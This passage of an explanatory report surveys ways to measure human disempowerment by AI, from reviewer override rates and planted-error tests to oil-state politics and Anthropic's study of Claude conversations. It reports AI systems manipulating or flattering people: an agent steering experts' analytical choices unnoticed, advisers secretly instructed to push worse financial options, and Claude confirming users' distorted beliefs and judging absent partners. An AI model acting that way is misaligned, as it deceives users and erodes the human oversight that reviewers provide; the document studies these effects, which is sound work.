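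Vague instructions also leave more of the decision to an AI. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested whether an AI agent drew different conclusions from data when the task's framing agreed or conflicted with the model's prior expectations. With neutral instructions, the conclusions under the two framings differed by 88 percentage points. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when they also identified measurements that could distort the estimate. Someone who knows what a good analysis looks like can therefore keep more control over the decision by writing more specific instructions, although 54 points is still a large gap.

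### What a low override rate can mean

A hospital might report that its doctors override only 2 per cent of an AI system's recommendations. The rate could be that low because the system is excellent or because the doctors approve its recommendations without checking them.

If the AI makes an error in 5 per cent of cases and reviewers override 2 per cent, they catch at most two errors in five, or 40 per cent. They catch that many only if every override corrects a real error. For 1,000 cases and 20 overrides, the possibilities include:

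| AI errors | Errors the reviewers correct | Errors that get through | Correct decisions they reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | 45 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose reviewers catch half of all errors and never reverse a correct decision. If the AI's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the override rate falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Boudreaux's trend would look alarming, even though the AI had improved and the reviewers were as careful as before.

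To interpret the rate, an organisation needs to know how often the AI is wrong. It could have independent experts redo a random sample of cases. This is expensive, especially if errors are rare and the sample has to be large, and planting errors costs less.

### Planting errors

To run the test that *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests, an organisation can mix known errors into ordinary cases and withdraw them before they affect anyone. Airport screening software similarly adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage.

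If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 30 and 50 per cent. Small tests can be falsely reassuring, because a team that catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14 per cent.

The organisation should also include cases it knows to be correct, to find out how often reviewers reverse a good decision. It can then estimate the AI's error rate, e:

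e = (o − f) / (c − f)

Here o is the ordinary override rate, c is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct cases they reverse. If o is 2 per cent, c is 40 per cent and reviewers never reverse a correct case, the AI's estimated error rate is 5 per cent, and reviewers miss 30 errors in every 1,000 cases. If they reverse 1 per cent of correct cases, the estimated error rate is about 2.6 per cent, and they miss about 15.

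These estimates assume that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. An implausibly high dose of a drug is easier to invent than a plausible dose for the wrong patient, but it is also easier to catch. Reviewers who expect a test may also pay more attention than usual, so an organisation that often plants errors will partly measure the effect of its own testing, though the extra attention might be a good reason to keep testing.

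Tests of this kind could also help show whether frequent approval requests tire people out. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a position paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people may pay less attention when an AI agent repeatedly asks for approval. An employer could plant equally difficult errors at the start and end of a shift, or compare staff who approve every action with staff who see only the risky ones.

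### Errors that reviewers see and let pass

Reviewers can notice errors without having any influence on the outcome. Suppose they notice 80 of 100 planted errors, but approving a case takes one click and rejecting it takes half an hour of paperwork. Their manager counts finished cases, so they report only 40 of the errors. The organisation then corrects 20 of those in time. A test that measures only whether reviewers notice errors would give a score of 80 per cent, even though only 20 per cent of the errors were corrected.

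Following each planted case to the end would reveal most, but not all, of this. A company that fears being sued may avoid acting on a real warning because doing so creates a record that it knew about the problem. A planted case carries no such risk, since nobody can sue over a patient or customer who doesn't exist. A commenter on the forum post adds that testers mostly plant the kinds of failure they expect. To find out how the institution treats real warnings, auditors would have to read old reports, check what happened next, and interview people who reported problems.

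### When there is no right answer

Planted errors work only for decisions with a right answer, and many professional decisions don't have one. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume an expert working with an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. The paper it summarises, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026), tested this assumption in a randomised trial.

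Researchers recruited 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that works out what causes what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended extending the service to all farms or ending it. The evaluation involved four analytical decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report.

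The professionals chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. A coin flip had determined which option the agent favoured, so people who ignored its preference would have disagreed with it half the time. The 86 per cent agreement is what would result if the coin had settled 72 per cent of the decisions and the professionals had settled the other 28 per cent on their own. An ordinary log would show an override rate of 14 per cent, which could be mistaken for fairly independent review. Giving an agent random preferences can therefore test how independently people review its judgement calls, as planting errors does for factual decisions.

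The coin flips also affected the final advice. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations using only the agent's side in the four analytical decisions, compared with 61 per cent by always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent also had a randomly chosen preference about the recommendation itself, which shifted the result by 17 percentage points, but this could be due to chance. The agent seems to have had more influence through early technical choices than through its advice on the final decision, just as the grants committee's AI has its influence before anyone votes.

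Most participants remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. An auditor who only interviewed them would have heard sensible reasons and concluded that people were in charge.

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median analysis took 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. An employer who saw these figures would want more AI, and would be right about the quality. Following the AI agent was also a reasonable way to save effort, because both options were defensible.

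The trial used a fictional client, participants had no lasting responsibility for the result, and according to KIberblick the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. These weaknesses could not easily explain an effect as large as 72 points, but people may defer less when their own reputation is at stake.

Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks an AI anything, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him. The trial suggests that this helps only partly. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed than when it agreed. IT之家 reports that research experience and self-rated expertise didn't reliably protect people either. The researchers suggest that agents should ask for the user's view first or present the best case for both options. They also warn of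 false consensus if many teams use the same model, the same problem as with the two AI committee members who always vote together, but across a whole profession.

### Expertise and satisfaction

Expertise did seem to help in a smaller study, which used a task where answers could be clearly wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent, while thinking aloud, on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but finished less of the test.

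Nobody assigned the participants to delegate more or less, so those who delegated most may have been the least able to do the task. Still, the two studies are consistent, because expertise lets people recognise an invalid solution but protects them less against a defensible choice that somebody else would have made differently.

User satisfaction is a poor substitute for either kind of test, because people can find an AI adviser helpful even when it steers them towards a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options for a financial or emotional decision before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers were misaligned, with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and some of these also used known influence tactics. The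 misaligned advisers shifted preferences towards the worse option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87 and 79 per cent of participants called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for a neutral one.

### Employees who become supervisors

Evidence from actual workplaces covers a longer period but measures less. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on interviews that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held with AI leaders at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025. Most of the companies were large, established firms in healthcare, retail, finance or manufacturing. Where they used generative AI, workers shifted from doing tasks towards supervising them. Some customer service staff, for example, went from talking to customers to overseeing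 a chatbot's conversations.

At Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, doctors used to send recordings of patient visits to an office abroad, where staff turned them into medical notes for the doctor to check and approve. The network has tried an AI tool that does the office's work. The doctor still formally has the final say, but nobody else listens to the recording, so the doctor's check matters more. Planting errors in the notes would show whether that check is good enough.

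Bristol Myers Squibb, a drug company, is a less obvious case. Staff preparing applications for the approval of new drugs used to find experts around the company and ask for their views. Armstrong and Shah call this the cafeteria problem, because people would go to the cafeteria to find the right colleague. The company wants AI to use documents the experts have already written to predict what they would say. Preparing an application takes the industry about six months, and the company hopes to cut this to three or four.

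An expert who answers a question in person can raise a doubt that nobody has written down. If the AI predicts the expert's answer instead, the expert loses that chance to influence the application. This resembles human disenfranchisement, although nobody has removed a vote. The expert may never have been listed on an approval form, so a count of formal decision-makers would stay the same.

People kept more control over the scope of AI at Lambda, the study's pseudonym for a large insurer. Its staff proposed more than 300 uses of generative AI in 2023, and about thirty became working applications. A committee reviewed proposals for financial effect and compliance with regulations and the company's principles. Other firms used a similar process, which supports Armstrong and Shah's view that managers have real discretion over how AI changes work. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition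 will reduce this discretion, and three years of early experiments is too short a period to test that.

Supervising can be a better or a worse job than the one it replaces. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace have interesting, well-paid work, while people who monitor factory machines often earn less. Reviewing AI output could become either kind of job. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs require, and they stress that supervisors need to understand what the system is doing and have a manageable workload.

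The study is good evidence that roles are changing at leading firms, but weak evidence about who makes the decisions. The researchers often spoke to managers instead of the employees who review the AI's work, and they didn't measure how many errors those employees catch. A manager may sincerely describe an employee as a supervisor even when that employee has only 72 seconds to review each case.

### Organisations without a voting rule

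The grants committee is easy to analyse because its five members decide by majority vote, but few organisations work this way. At the pump maker, a large purchase might need a manager's request, the finance department's approval and a director's signature, and a casual remark from the chair might still stop it. Nobody could confidently list the decisive coalitions there.

Records of past decisions don't show who decided when people and an AI agree. If three managers agree with an AI's recommendation in 98 cases out of 100, they may have reached the same conclusions independently or they may be following it. Researchers can tell the difference only from cases where the managers and the AI disagree, or by deliberately varying the recommendation, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did. The coalition metrics are therefore most useful for bodies with written rules, such as boards, regulators and legislatures.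 Even there, the rules specify who could block a decision, but those people may not have the time or knowledge to do it.

Organisations also make decisions at more than one level. If three AI systems and two people run a foundation's grants committee, the AI systems can outvote the people on any grant. But if the foundation's human trustees can dismiss the committee by a simple vote, people still control who makes the awards. An audit should report both levels, because an AI system that awards grants is much less worrying than one that also helps decide whether it is replaced. Moon and Boudreaux's recommendations for minimum human participation, and for checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, also depend on the difference between these levels.

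Like a single score for human agency, composition doesn't show how power is shared among people. None of the three metrics takes account of what the decision-makers decide. A committee of AI systems that funds exactly the research the public wants could serve people better than an all-human committee that gives every grant to its members' friends. Moon and Boudreaux measure who holds power, so measuring whether people benefit requires other metrics.

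*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses social choice theory in a way that comes closer to this. It treats a deployed AI system as a rule that turns people's preferences into a result, and judges the rule by standard criteria, such as never choosing an option when everybody prefers another. Suppose an AI system sets the nurses' shifts at a hospital, and nobody reviews the rota. If the system reliably gives nurses the shifts they ask for, it passes this kind of test, even though no person makes the final decision. On the coalition metrics, the nurses have kept much of their control if their requests count as votes, but none if only the final decision counts.

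## Measuring how far governments still depend on citizens

Voting rules show who can settle a public decision, but not why those in power follow them. Part of the reason, according to Kulveit and colleagues, is that states can't run without their citizens. People pay taxes, do the paperwork and serve in the army, and most do so without being forced. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. The sociologist Charles Tilly, like Duvenaud, argued that this reliance helped make governments more inclusive.

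Governments would have less reason to serve their citizens if AI systems earned the money and did the work. No government has reached that point, so the argument relies on the closest existing cases, which are states funded by oil.

### The intelligence curse

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on its citizens. Many of these countries have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict that AI will give governments and large companies everywhere the incentives of a rentier state.

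Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power, by voting or by revolt. A government builds schools partly because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If AI does the work instead, the school no longer pays for itself. They expect AI to weaken the incentive to look after people more than oil wealth does. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, army and ministries, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out.

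They also quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that complicates the argument. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so, is therefore wrong to list Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

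Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. They argue that rulers who face a credible threat spend oil money on welfare, and the others keep it. On this account, Omanis had influence that did not depend on their taxes. Drago and Laine reply that AI would weaken this influence too, because surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless.

### Does oil weaken democracy?

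The main statistical study is *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* by the political scientist Michael Ross (2001). Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and scored each from 0 to 10 for democracy. He then tested whether a country's fuel exports, as a percentage of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for the country's earlier score, average income, the Muslim share of its population, and membership of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

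Each percentage point of GDP from fuel exports lowered the later score by about 0.035. For a country like Angola or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45 per cent of GDP, that comes to roughly 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the income goes to them instead of the state.

Ross reports a weakness in this result in a footnote. Oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that gives each country its own baseline and so compares it with its own past. Without fixed effects, researchers could mistakenly attribute Saudi Arabia's monarchy to oil, although the monarchy is older than the country's oil industry.

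Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo centred their 2011 challenge on this. They assembled data going back to 1800, applied fixed effects and found no evidence that oil or minerals hold back democracy. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries separately and concluded that 45 had either benefited or been unaffected.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyse the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and argue that the 53 countries need a comparison group. If oil states gain two points on a democracy scale while other states gain five, oil may have reduced their gain by three points even though they all improved. They also point out that no country produced much oil before 1918, and that foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980,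 those without oil did so more than twice as often, and the effect of oil remains when the analysis includes fixed effects.

Ross was defending his own earlier finding, and he and Andersen divided the period after others had analysed it. But the nationalisations are a good reason to divide it, and the result is similar for any dividing year from 1982 to 1990. Haber and Menaldo seem to be right about most of the past two centuries, and Ross about the decades in which governments controlled the money.

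### What carries over to AI profits

The oil evidence supports a narrower claim than Drago and Laine's. It suggests that oil money has helped dictatorships survive since about 1980, but it is much weaker evidence that oil money can destroy an established democracy. In Ross's model, a country of 20 million people that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year loses 0.93 points on its democracy score if its average income was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Ross notes that large discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

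Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti with a similar result, that most countries became less democratic after they found oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. Strong institutions may not protect a country forever, though. In a model described by Princeton University, resource regions that start with more human and social capital are much more likely to escape the resource curse, but a shock such as a fall in commodity prices can still push a diversified region into dependence.

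Norway, the usual example of a democracy that handled its oil well, shows that a democracy can survive a large income that nobody worked for. But oil pays for only about a quarter of its government's spending, and Norwegians still staff its hospitals, ministries and army. Neither Norway nor any other country can show what happens when the state no longer needs its people's work.

Most governments might not get the money from AI. In Andersen and Ross's account, oil began to protect dictators only once their governments could collect the profits. Private companies in a few countries earn most of the profits from AI, so a country without such a company could lose taxes on wages and gain little in return, leaving its government short of money, unlike a rentier state. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a model of countries that tax labour more heavily than capital, finds that if foreign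 investors own all the capital that automation adds, the income they take abroad escapes the country's consumption tax and may escape its capital tax too.

Ross's test of the taxation argument also applies poorly to AI. He found that countries that raised more of their revenue from ordinary taxes were more democratic the following year, but this link explained only about 17 per cent of oil's effect on democracy and faded within two or three years. His measure counts taxes on company profits as well as wages, so a state funded by taxes on AI companies would score as well as one funded by taxes on its workers.

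### How much revenue comes from work

A better indicator for AI would separate taxes on work from taxes on capital income. Suppose a government taxes wages at 35 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent, and workers earn 60 of every 100 the economy produces. It collects 21 from workers and 6 from owners, so 78 per cent of its revenue comes from work. If the workers' share halves to 30, it collects 10.5 from each group, so total revenue falls from 27 to 21 and work provides half of it. To get back to 27 without economic growth, the government would have to raise the tax rate on capital income to nearly 24 per cent, and work would then provide 39 per cent of revenue.

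The OECD has started to publish the figures needed for this measure. OECD (2025) splits income tax by source for 29 countries, because the tax falls on pensions, rents and dividends as well as wages. For the US, the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) gives the taxes that employers and others withhold from payments, which come mostly from wages. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports the change in corporate tax, and the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) gives the average for its members.

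| Place and period | Source of revenue | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark, 2023 | Income tax on employees' pay | 17.1% of GDP |
| Australia and New Zealand, 2023 | Income tax on employees' pay | 10.8% of GDP in each |
| US, October–November 2025 | Withheld taxes | 74% of federal receipts |
| US, October 2025–June 2026 | Corporate income tax | 6.6% of federal receipts, down from 8.9% a year earlier |
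| OECD average, 2023 | Corporate income tax | 11.9% of tax revenue |

The US figure for withheld taxes is probably a little high for a full year, because companies pay most of their tax in other months. Even so, the US government clearly still depends on its people's work for revenue. Its corporate tax receipts fell by 24 per cent while corporate profits were rising, and a likely reason is a 2025 law that lets companies deduct investments immediately. A boom in AI investment can therefore reduce the taxes companies pay, at least at first.

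Other rich countries show no sign of moving away from taxing work either. Income tax revenue rose as a share of GDP in 28 of 36 OECD countries in 2024, according to the OECD. The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026) reports that taxes on a single worker with an average wage reached 35.1 per cent of the cost of employing them in 2025, the highest since 2016. These governments have more reason to keep people in work, but higher taxes on wages also give employers another reason to prefer AI.

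Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when governments' revenue looks more like that of Norway or Saudi Arabia than the OECD average. A rising share of revenue from corporate tax would not be enough to show this, because companies full of human workers also pay it. Across 135 countries and territories, the average share rose from 12.3 per cent in 2000 to 17.3 per cent in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026), and AI can't explain much of that. A rise would be more convincing evidence if revenue from wages fell at the same time.

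### How many people could refuse an order

In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed. Soldiers can also restrain a government without refusing an order. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers may let others overthrow a government that badly harms the population the soldiers come from.

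The number of soldiers and police officers is easy to track but hard to interpret. The US had about 2 million active-duty troops in 1990 and has about 1.3 million now, and Britain's regular forces shrank by about half over the same period. The end of the Cold War explains most of both declines, and neither country became a dictatorship.

A more useful measure is the number of people who would have to refuse before an operation failed. If a government needs 2,000 officers to clear a square, and the operation fails when a quarter of them stay home, 500 refusals would stop it. If 40 drone operators can do the same job, and the operation still fails when a quarter refuse, ten refusals would stop it, so each operator has far more power than each officer had. But a government can find 40 loyal people much more easily than 2,000, and if the drones need no operators, there is nobody left to refuse.

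Oil hasn't freed rulers from needing soldiers. Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their militaries, which bought better equipment, but he didn't find that a larger share of their workforce served in them.

Armed forces mostly use AI to help people decide faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes software from defence contractors that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes sequences of steps for an attack. The US programme Joint All-Domain Command and Control uses AI to organise incoming information for commanders. These systems take over staff work before they replace anyone who might refuse to shoot. An audit could check which orders a force can carry out without any person agreeing, and whether it could use the weapons involved against its own citizens.

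### Ministers, judges and benefit offices

Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister in September 2025. The government had built it with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models, and since January it had served as a chatbot that helped people navigate online public services. The government planned to reduce corruption by handing decisions on public contracts to Diella step by step.

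Diella's appointment as a virtual minister was mostly symbolic. The presidential decree made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for creating and running Diella, so a person kept the legal authority. Diella would have real authority if it could award contracts by default and officials needed a good reason to overturn its choices. It would have more if it could reject a company the prime minister favoured. Public tender records, unlike the title, would show whether it has these powers.

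In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law written by ChatGPT. Ramiro Rosário, a councillor, had asked it for a bill to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters, and he revealed who had written the bill only after it passed. Rosário chose the policy and the councillors could have rejected it, but ChatGPT added a provision he hadn't asked for, a 30-day deadline for replacing the meters. A count of bills that AI helped to draft would not separate what people chose from what AI added. It would be more informative to record which provisions came from the AI and how many of them legislators changed.

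Courts have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Judges in parts of the US see a score from a program called COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected that he couldn't examine how the program's maker calculated his score. The state's supreme court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider the score but not let it determine the sentence. The ruling leaves formal authority with judges. To measure how much the score influences sentences in practice, researchers would need to compare sentences for similar defendants with different scores.

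The simplest system, an Australian scheme nicknamed Robodebt, also had the most power over people's lives. Between 2015 and 2019, it looked for people who had been overpaid benefits by taking their annual income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other six. The scheme would assign them an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, so they would appear to have worked while claiming. People flagged this way had to prove that they owed nothing.

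Staff had previously checked such mismatches. After that step was removed, the government wrongly demanded more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. Robodebt was ordinary automation rather than AI, but it shows that a system can have real authority without a title or any intelligence if its decisions take effect by default and citizens have to object to stop them. Agencies could publish how many decisions take effect without a person reviewing them, how many people appeal and how long corrections take.

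### Whether public opinion still predicts policy

The most direct test of citizens' influence is whether governments do what citizens want. Researchers can compare how often proposals become law when 80 per cent of people support them and when only 20 per cent do. If the two rates are the same, public support makes no difference to whether a proposal becomes law.

In Gilens and Page's US data, proposals passed about 45 per cent of the time when four in five wealthy Americans supported them, and 18 per cent when one in five did. The views of average citizens had almost no separate effect. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found that policy in Germany also followed the preferences of better-off citizens more than those of the poor.

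The gap for average Americans is already near zero, so AI could hardly reduce it further. The gap for the wealthy may be more revealing. If it grew, power would be moving from many people to a few. If it shrank and no other group gained influence, people as a whole might be losing influence.

The measure can fail if a government uses AI to persuade people to support its plans, because opinion would then predict policy almost perfectly even if citizens had no influence on it. Researchers would have to check whether opinion or policy changed first, and repeat the comparison for issues on which the government had not campaigned.

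### When the state replaces wages

Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI to pay people an income in place of lost wages may only make them dependent on the state instead of on the economic value of their work. They would need the state to keep treating them well at the same time as it stopped needing them.

Suppose a woman earns $50,000 and pays $15,000 in tax. The government loses money if she goes on strike or emigrates, so she has some leverage. If AI does her job instead and the government pays her $25,000 a year, the government saves $25,000 when she emigrates. She no longer has that leverage, and the government can threaten to stop paying her.

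Alaska is a small-scale example. It has no state income tax, depends heavily on oil money and pays every resident a yearly dividend from an investment fund. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend to $1,022 per person, about half of what the usual formula would have given. The state's supreme court ruled that the dividend had to compete for funding with everything else in the budget. Walker abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018, and the winner had promised to restore the full payment. Most dividends since then have still been below the formula amount.

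Alaskans could punish a politician for the cut without being able to reverse it. Many also preferred to spend the money on schools and other services, so this was partly an ordinary disagreement among voters. Most Alaskans have jobs, so a smaller dividend threatens them much less than it would threaten people with no other income.

### What voters can still do

The strongest reply to this argument is that people would keep their votes, which count the same whether or not they have jobs. Retired people pay little tax on work and could not credibly threaten to strike, but politicians in rich democracies compete hard for their support and rarely dare to cut their pensions. The victims of Robodebt also had little economic power, yet a legal challenge forced the government to admit that the debts were unlawful, and it repaid the money.

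Drago and Laine partly accept this reply, since they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. But the example of pensioners is only partly reassuring, because they live among workers who pay for the pensions and expect to retire one day themselves. Robodebt's victims also needed human lawyers and judges, and officials who obeyed the ruling. If AI systems did those jobs too, votes and rights would depend on whoever controlled the systems.

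People might also lose interest in voting if life were comfortable. The writer Ruxandra Teslo calls one version of this future "Handover", according to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026). In it, people would be safe and well supported but have little say in important public choices. Some who expect this future would welcome it because they trust AI more than politicians.

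Researchers could test the two views against each other if AI puts many people out of work. If governments serve whoever can vote them out, support for the unemployed should become more generous as their share of the electorate grows. If governments mainly serve whoever pays for them, that support should fall behind national income as tax revenue from work shrinks, even in countries with fair elections.

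## Measuring AI's influence on personal judgment and culture

Votes protect people only if voters can work out for themselves what is happening and what they want. An AI system that shaped those views could weaken people's influence without taking anyone's job or vote. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, was the first large-scale attempt to look for such effects in real conversations. When the paper came out, Sharma and Miles McCain worked at Anthropic, whose product they had studied. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote Kulveit and colleagues' paper.

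### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could cause reality distortion by convincing this person that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It could cause value judgment distortion by pressing them, without their noticing, to put economic needs first when they care more about nature. Action distortion would occur if the person knew the facts and their own values but, short of time, let the AI write their public comment, and the comment misstated their position.

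A transcript rarely shows what someone deeply values or what they do afterwards, so the researchers mostly measure disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation is of a type that could lead to disempowerment. They compare this to seeing a doctor. Doctors control access to prescriptions and shape how patients understand their illness, so seeing one always carries this potential, even though a good doctor does the patient no harm.

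The researchers also looked for four amplifying factors, which might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves. The factors are vulnerability (such as a personal crisis), emotional attachment to the AI, reliance on it to get through the day, and authority projection, in which the user treats the AI as a superior.

### How Claude rated the conversations

The sample contained 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had harmful aims, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for the three kinds of potential and the four amplifying factors. It also summarised the behaviour it found, and software grouped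 similar summaries so that the researchers could study patterns without seeing anyone's messages.

To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. Coming within one level is a loose test, because someone who always answered "mild" would pass it except when the other rating was "severe". In a separate test, the small model discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

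Rating errors matter more when what is being counted is rare. Opus rated reality distortion potential as severe in about 1,140 conversations, roughly 1 per cent of those it rated. If it wrongly rated just one in 200 of all those conversations as severe, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations is far too small to rule out that error rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise, and the severe rates are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

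### How often the patterns appear

Anthropic gives approximate rates for each level in its summary of the research:

| Pattern | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
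| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe potential of each kind appears in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds add up to about 28,000 conversations, or at most 1.9 per cent of the sample.

The rate depends heavily on the subject. Opus rated about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential, and about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use, the figure was below 1 per cent. The overall rate would therefore fall if more programmers started using Claude, even if nobody's personal conversations changed.

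Oddly, severe authority projection looks more common than moderate, and some of these ratings are mistakes. Opus also flagged conversations in which the user played the master and had Claude play the servant, the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

In conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, Claude mostly agreed with the user and seldom made things up. A user who suspected surveillance might ask whether they were crazy, get the answer "CONFIRMED", and then make a larger claim. Most of these conversations escalated like this. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling.

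When values were at stake, users asked questions such as "am I wrong?" and Claude judged people it knew only from the user's account, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". In cases of action distortion potential, it wrote whole messages for users to send to romantic interests, sometimes telling them how many hours to wait first.

Users usually asked for this help and seldom objected to what they got. Anthropic concludes that making its models less eager to agree is necessary but not enough, because people also hand over their judgment voluntarily. All four amplifying factors made disempowerment potential more likely, and the rate mostly rose with the factor's severity.

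### What one in a thousand means

Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot. If one in a thousand had severe potential, that would be 100,000 conversations a day. At the rate the researchers measured, about 76,000 would have severe reality distortion potential. About 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user.

These figures count conversations, not people. The 36.5 million could come from 100,000 deeply dependent people who each have one such conversation every day, or from 36.5 million people who each have one a year. The study can't distinguish between these cases because it didn't link conversations by the same user.

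Single conversations can't show lasting dependence. Someone who asks for help with ten messages to an ex-partner in one night may never do it again, while someone who asks for help with one message a day for a year looks like a casual user in every transcript.

Researchers have to follow people over time to see the difference. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with an AI companion called Day. The researchers then interviewed them and revealed what goal Day had been pursuing in each conversation. They found that control shifted from turn to turn, as participants set boundaries and Day steered the conversation. The study is too small to show how common dependence is, but interviews let researchers ask people what they noticed at the time, which transcripts don't record.

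### From potential to harm

Opus also checked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief or acted against their own values. It found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of all conversations, about one in ten of those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. It found signs of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent of all conversations, about one in fifty of those with action distortion potential. It found no such signs for value judgments.

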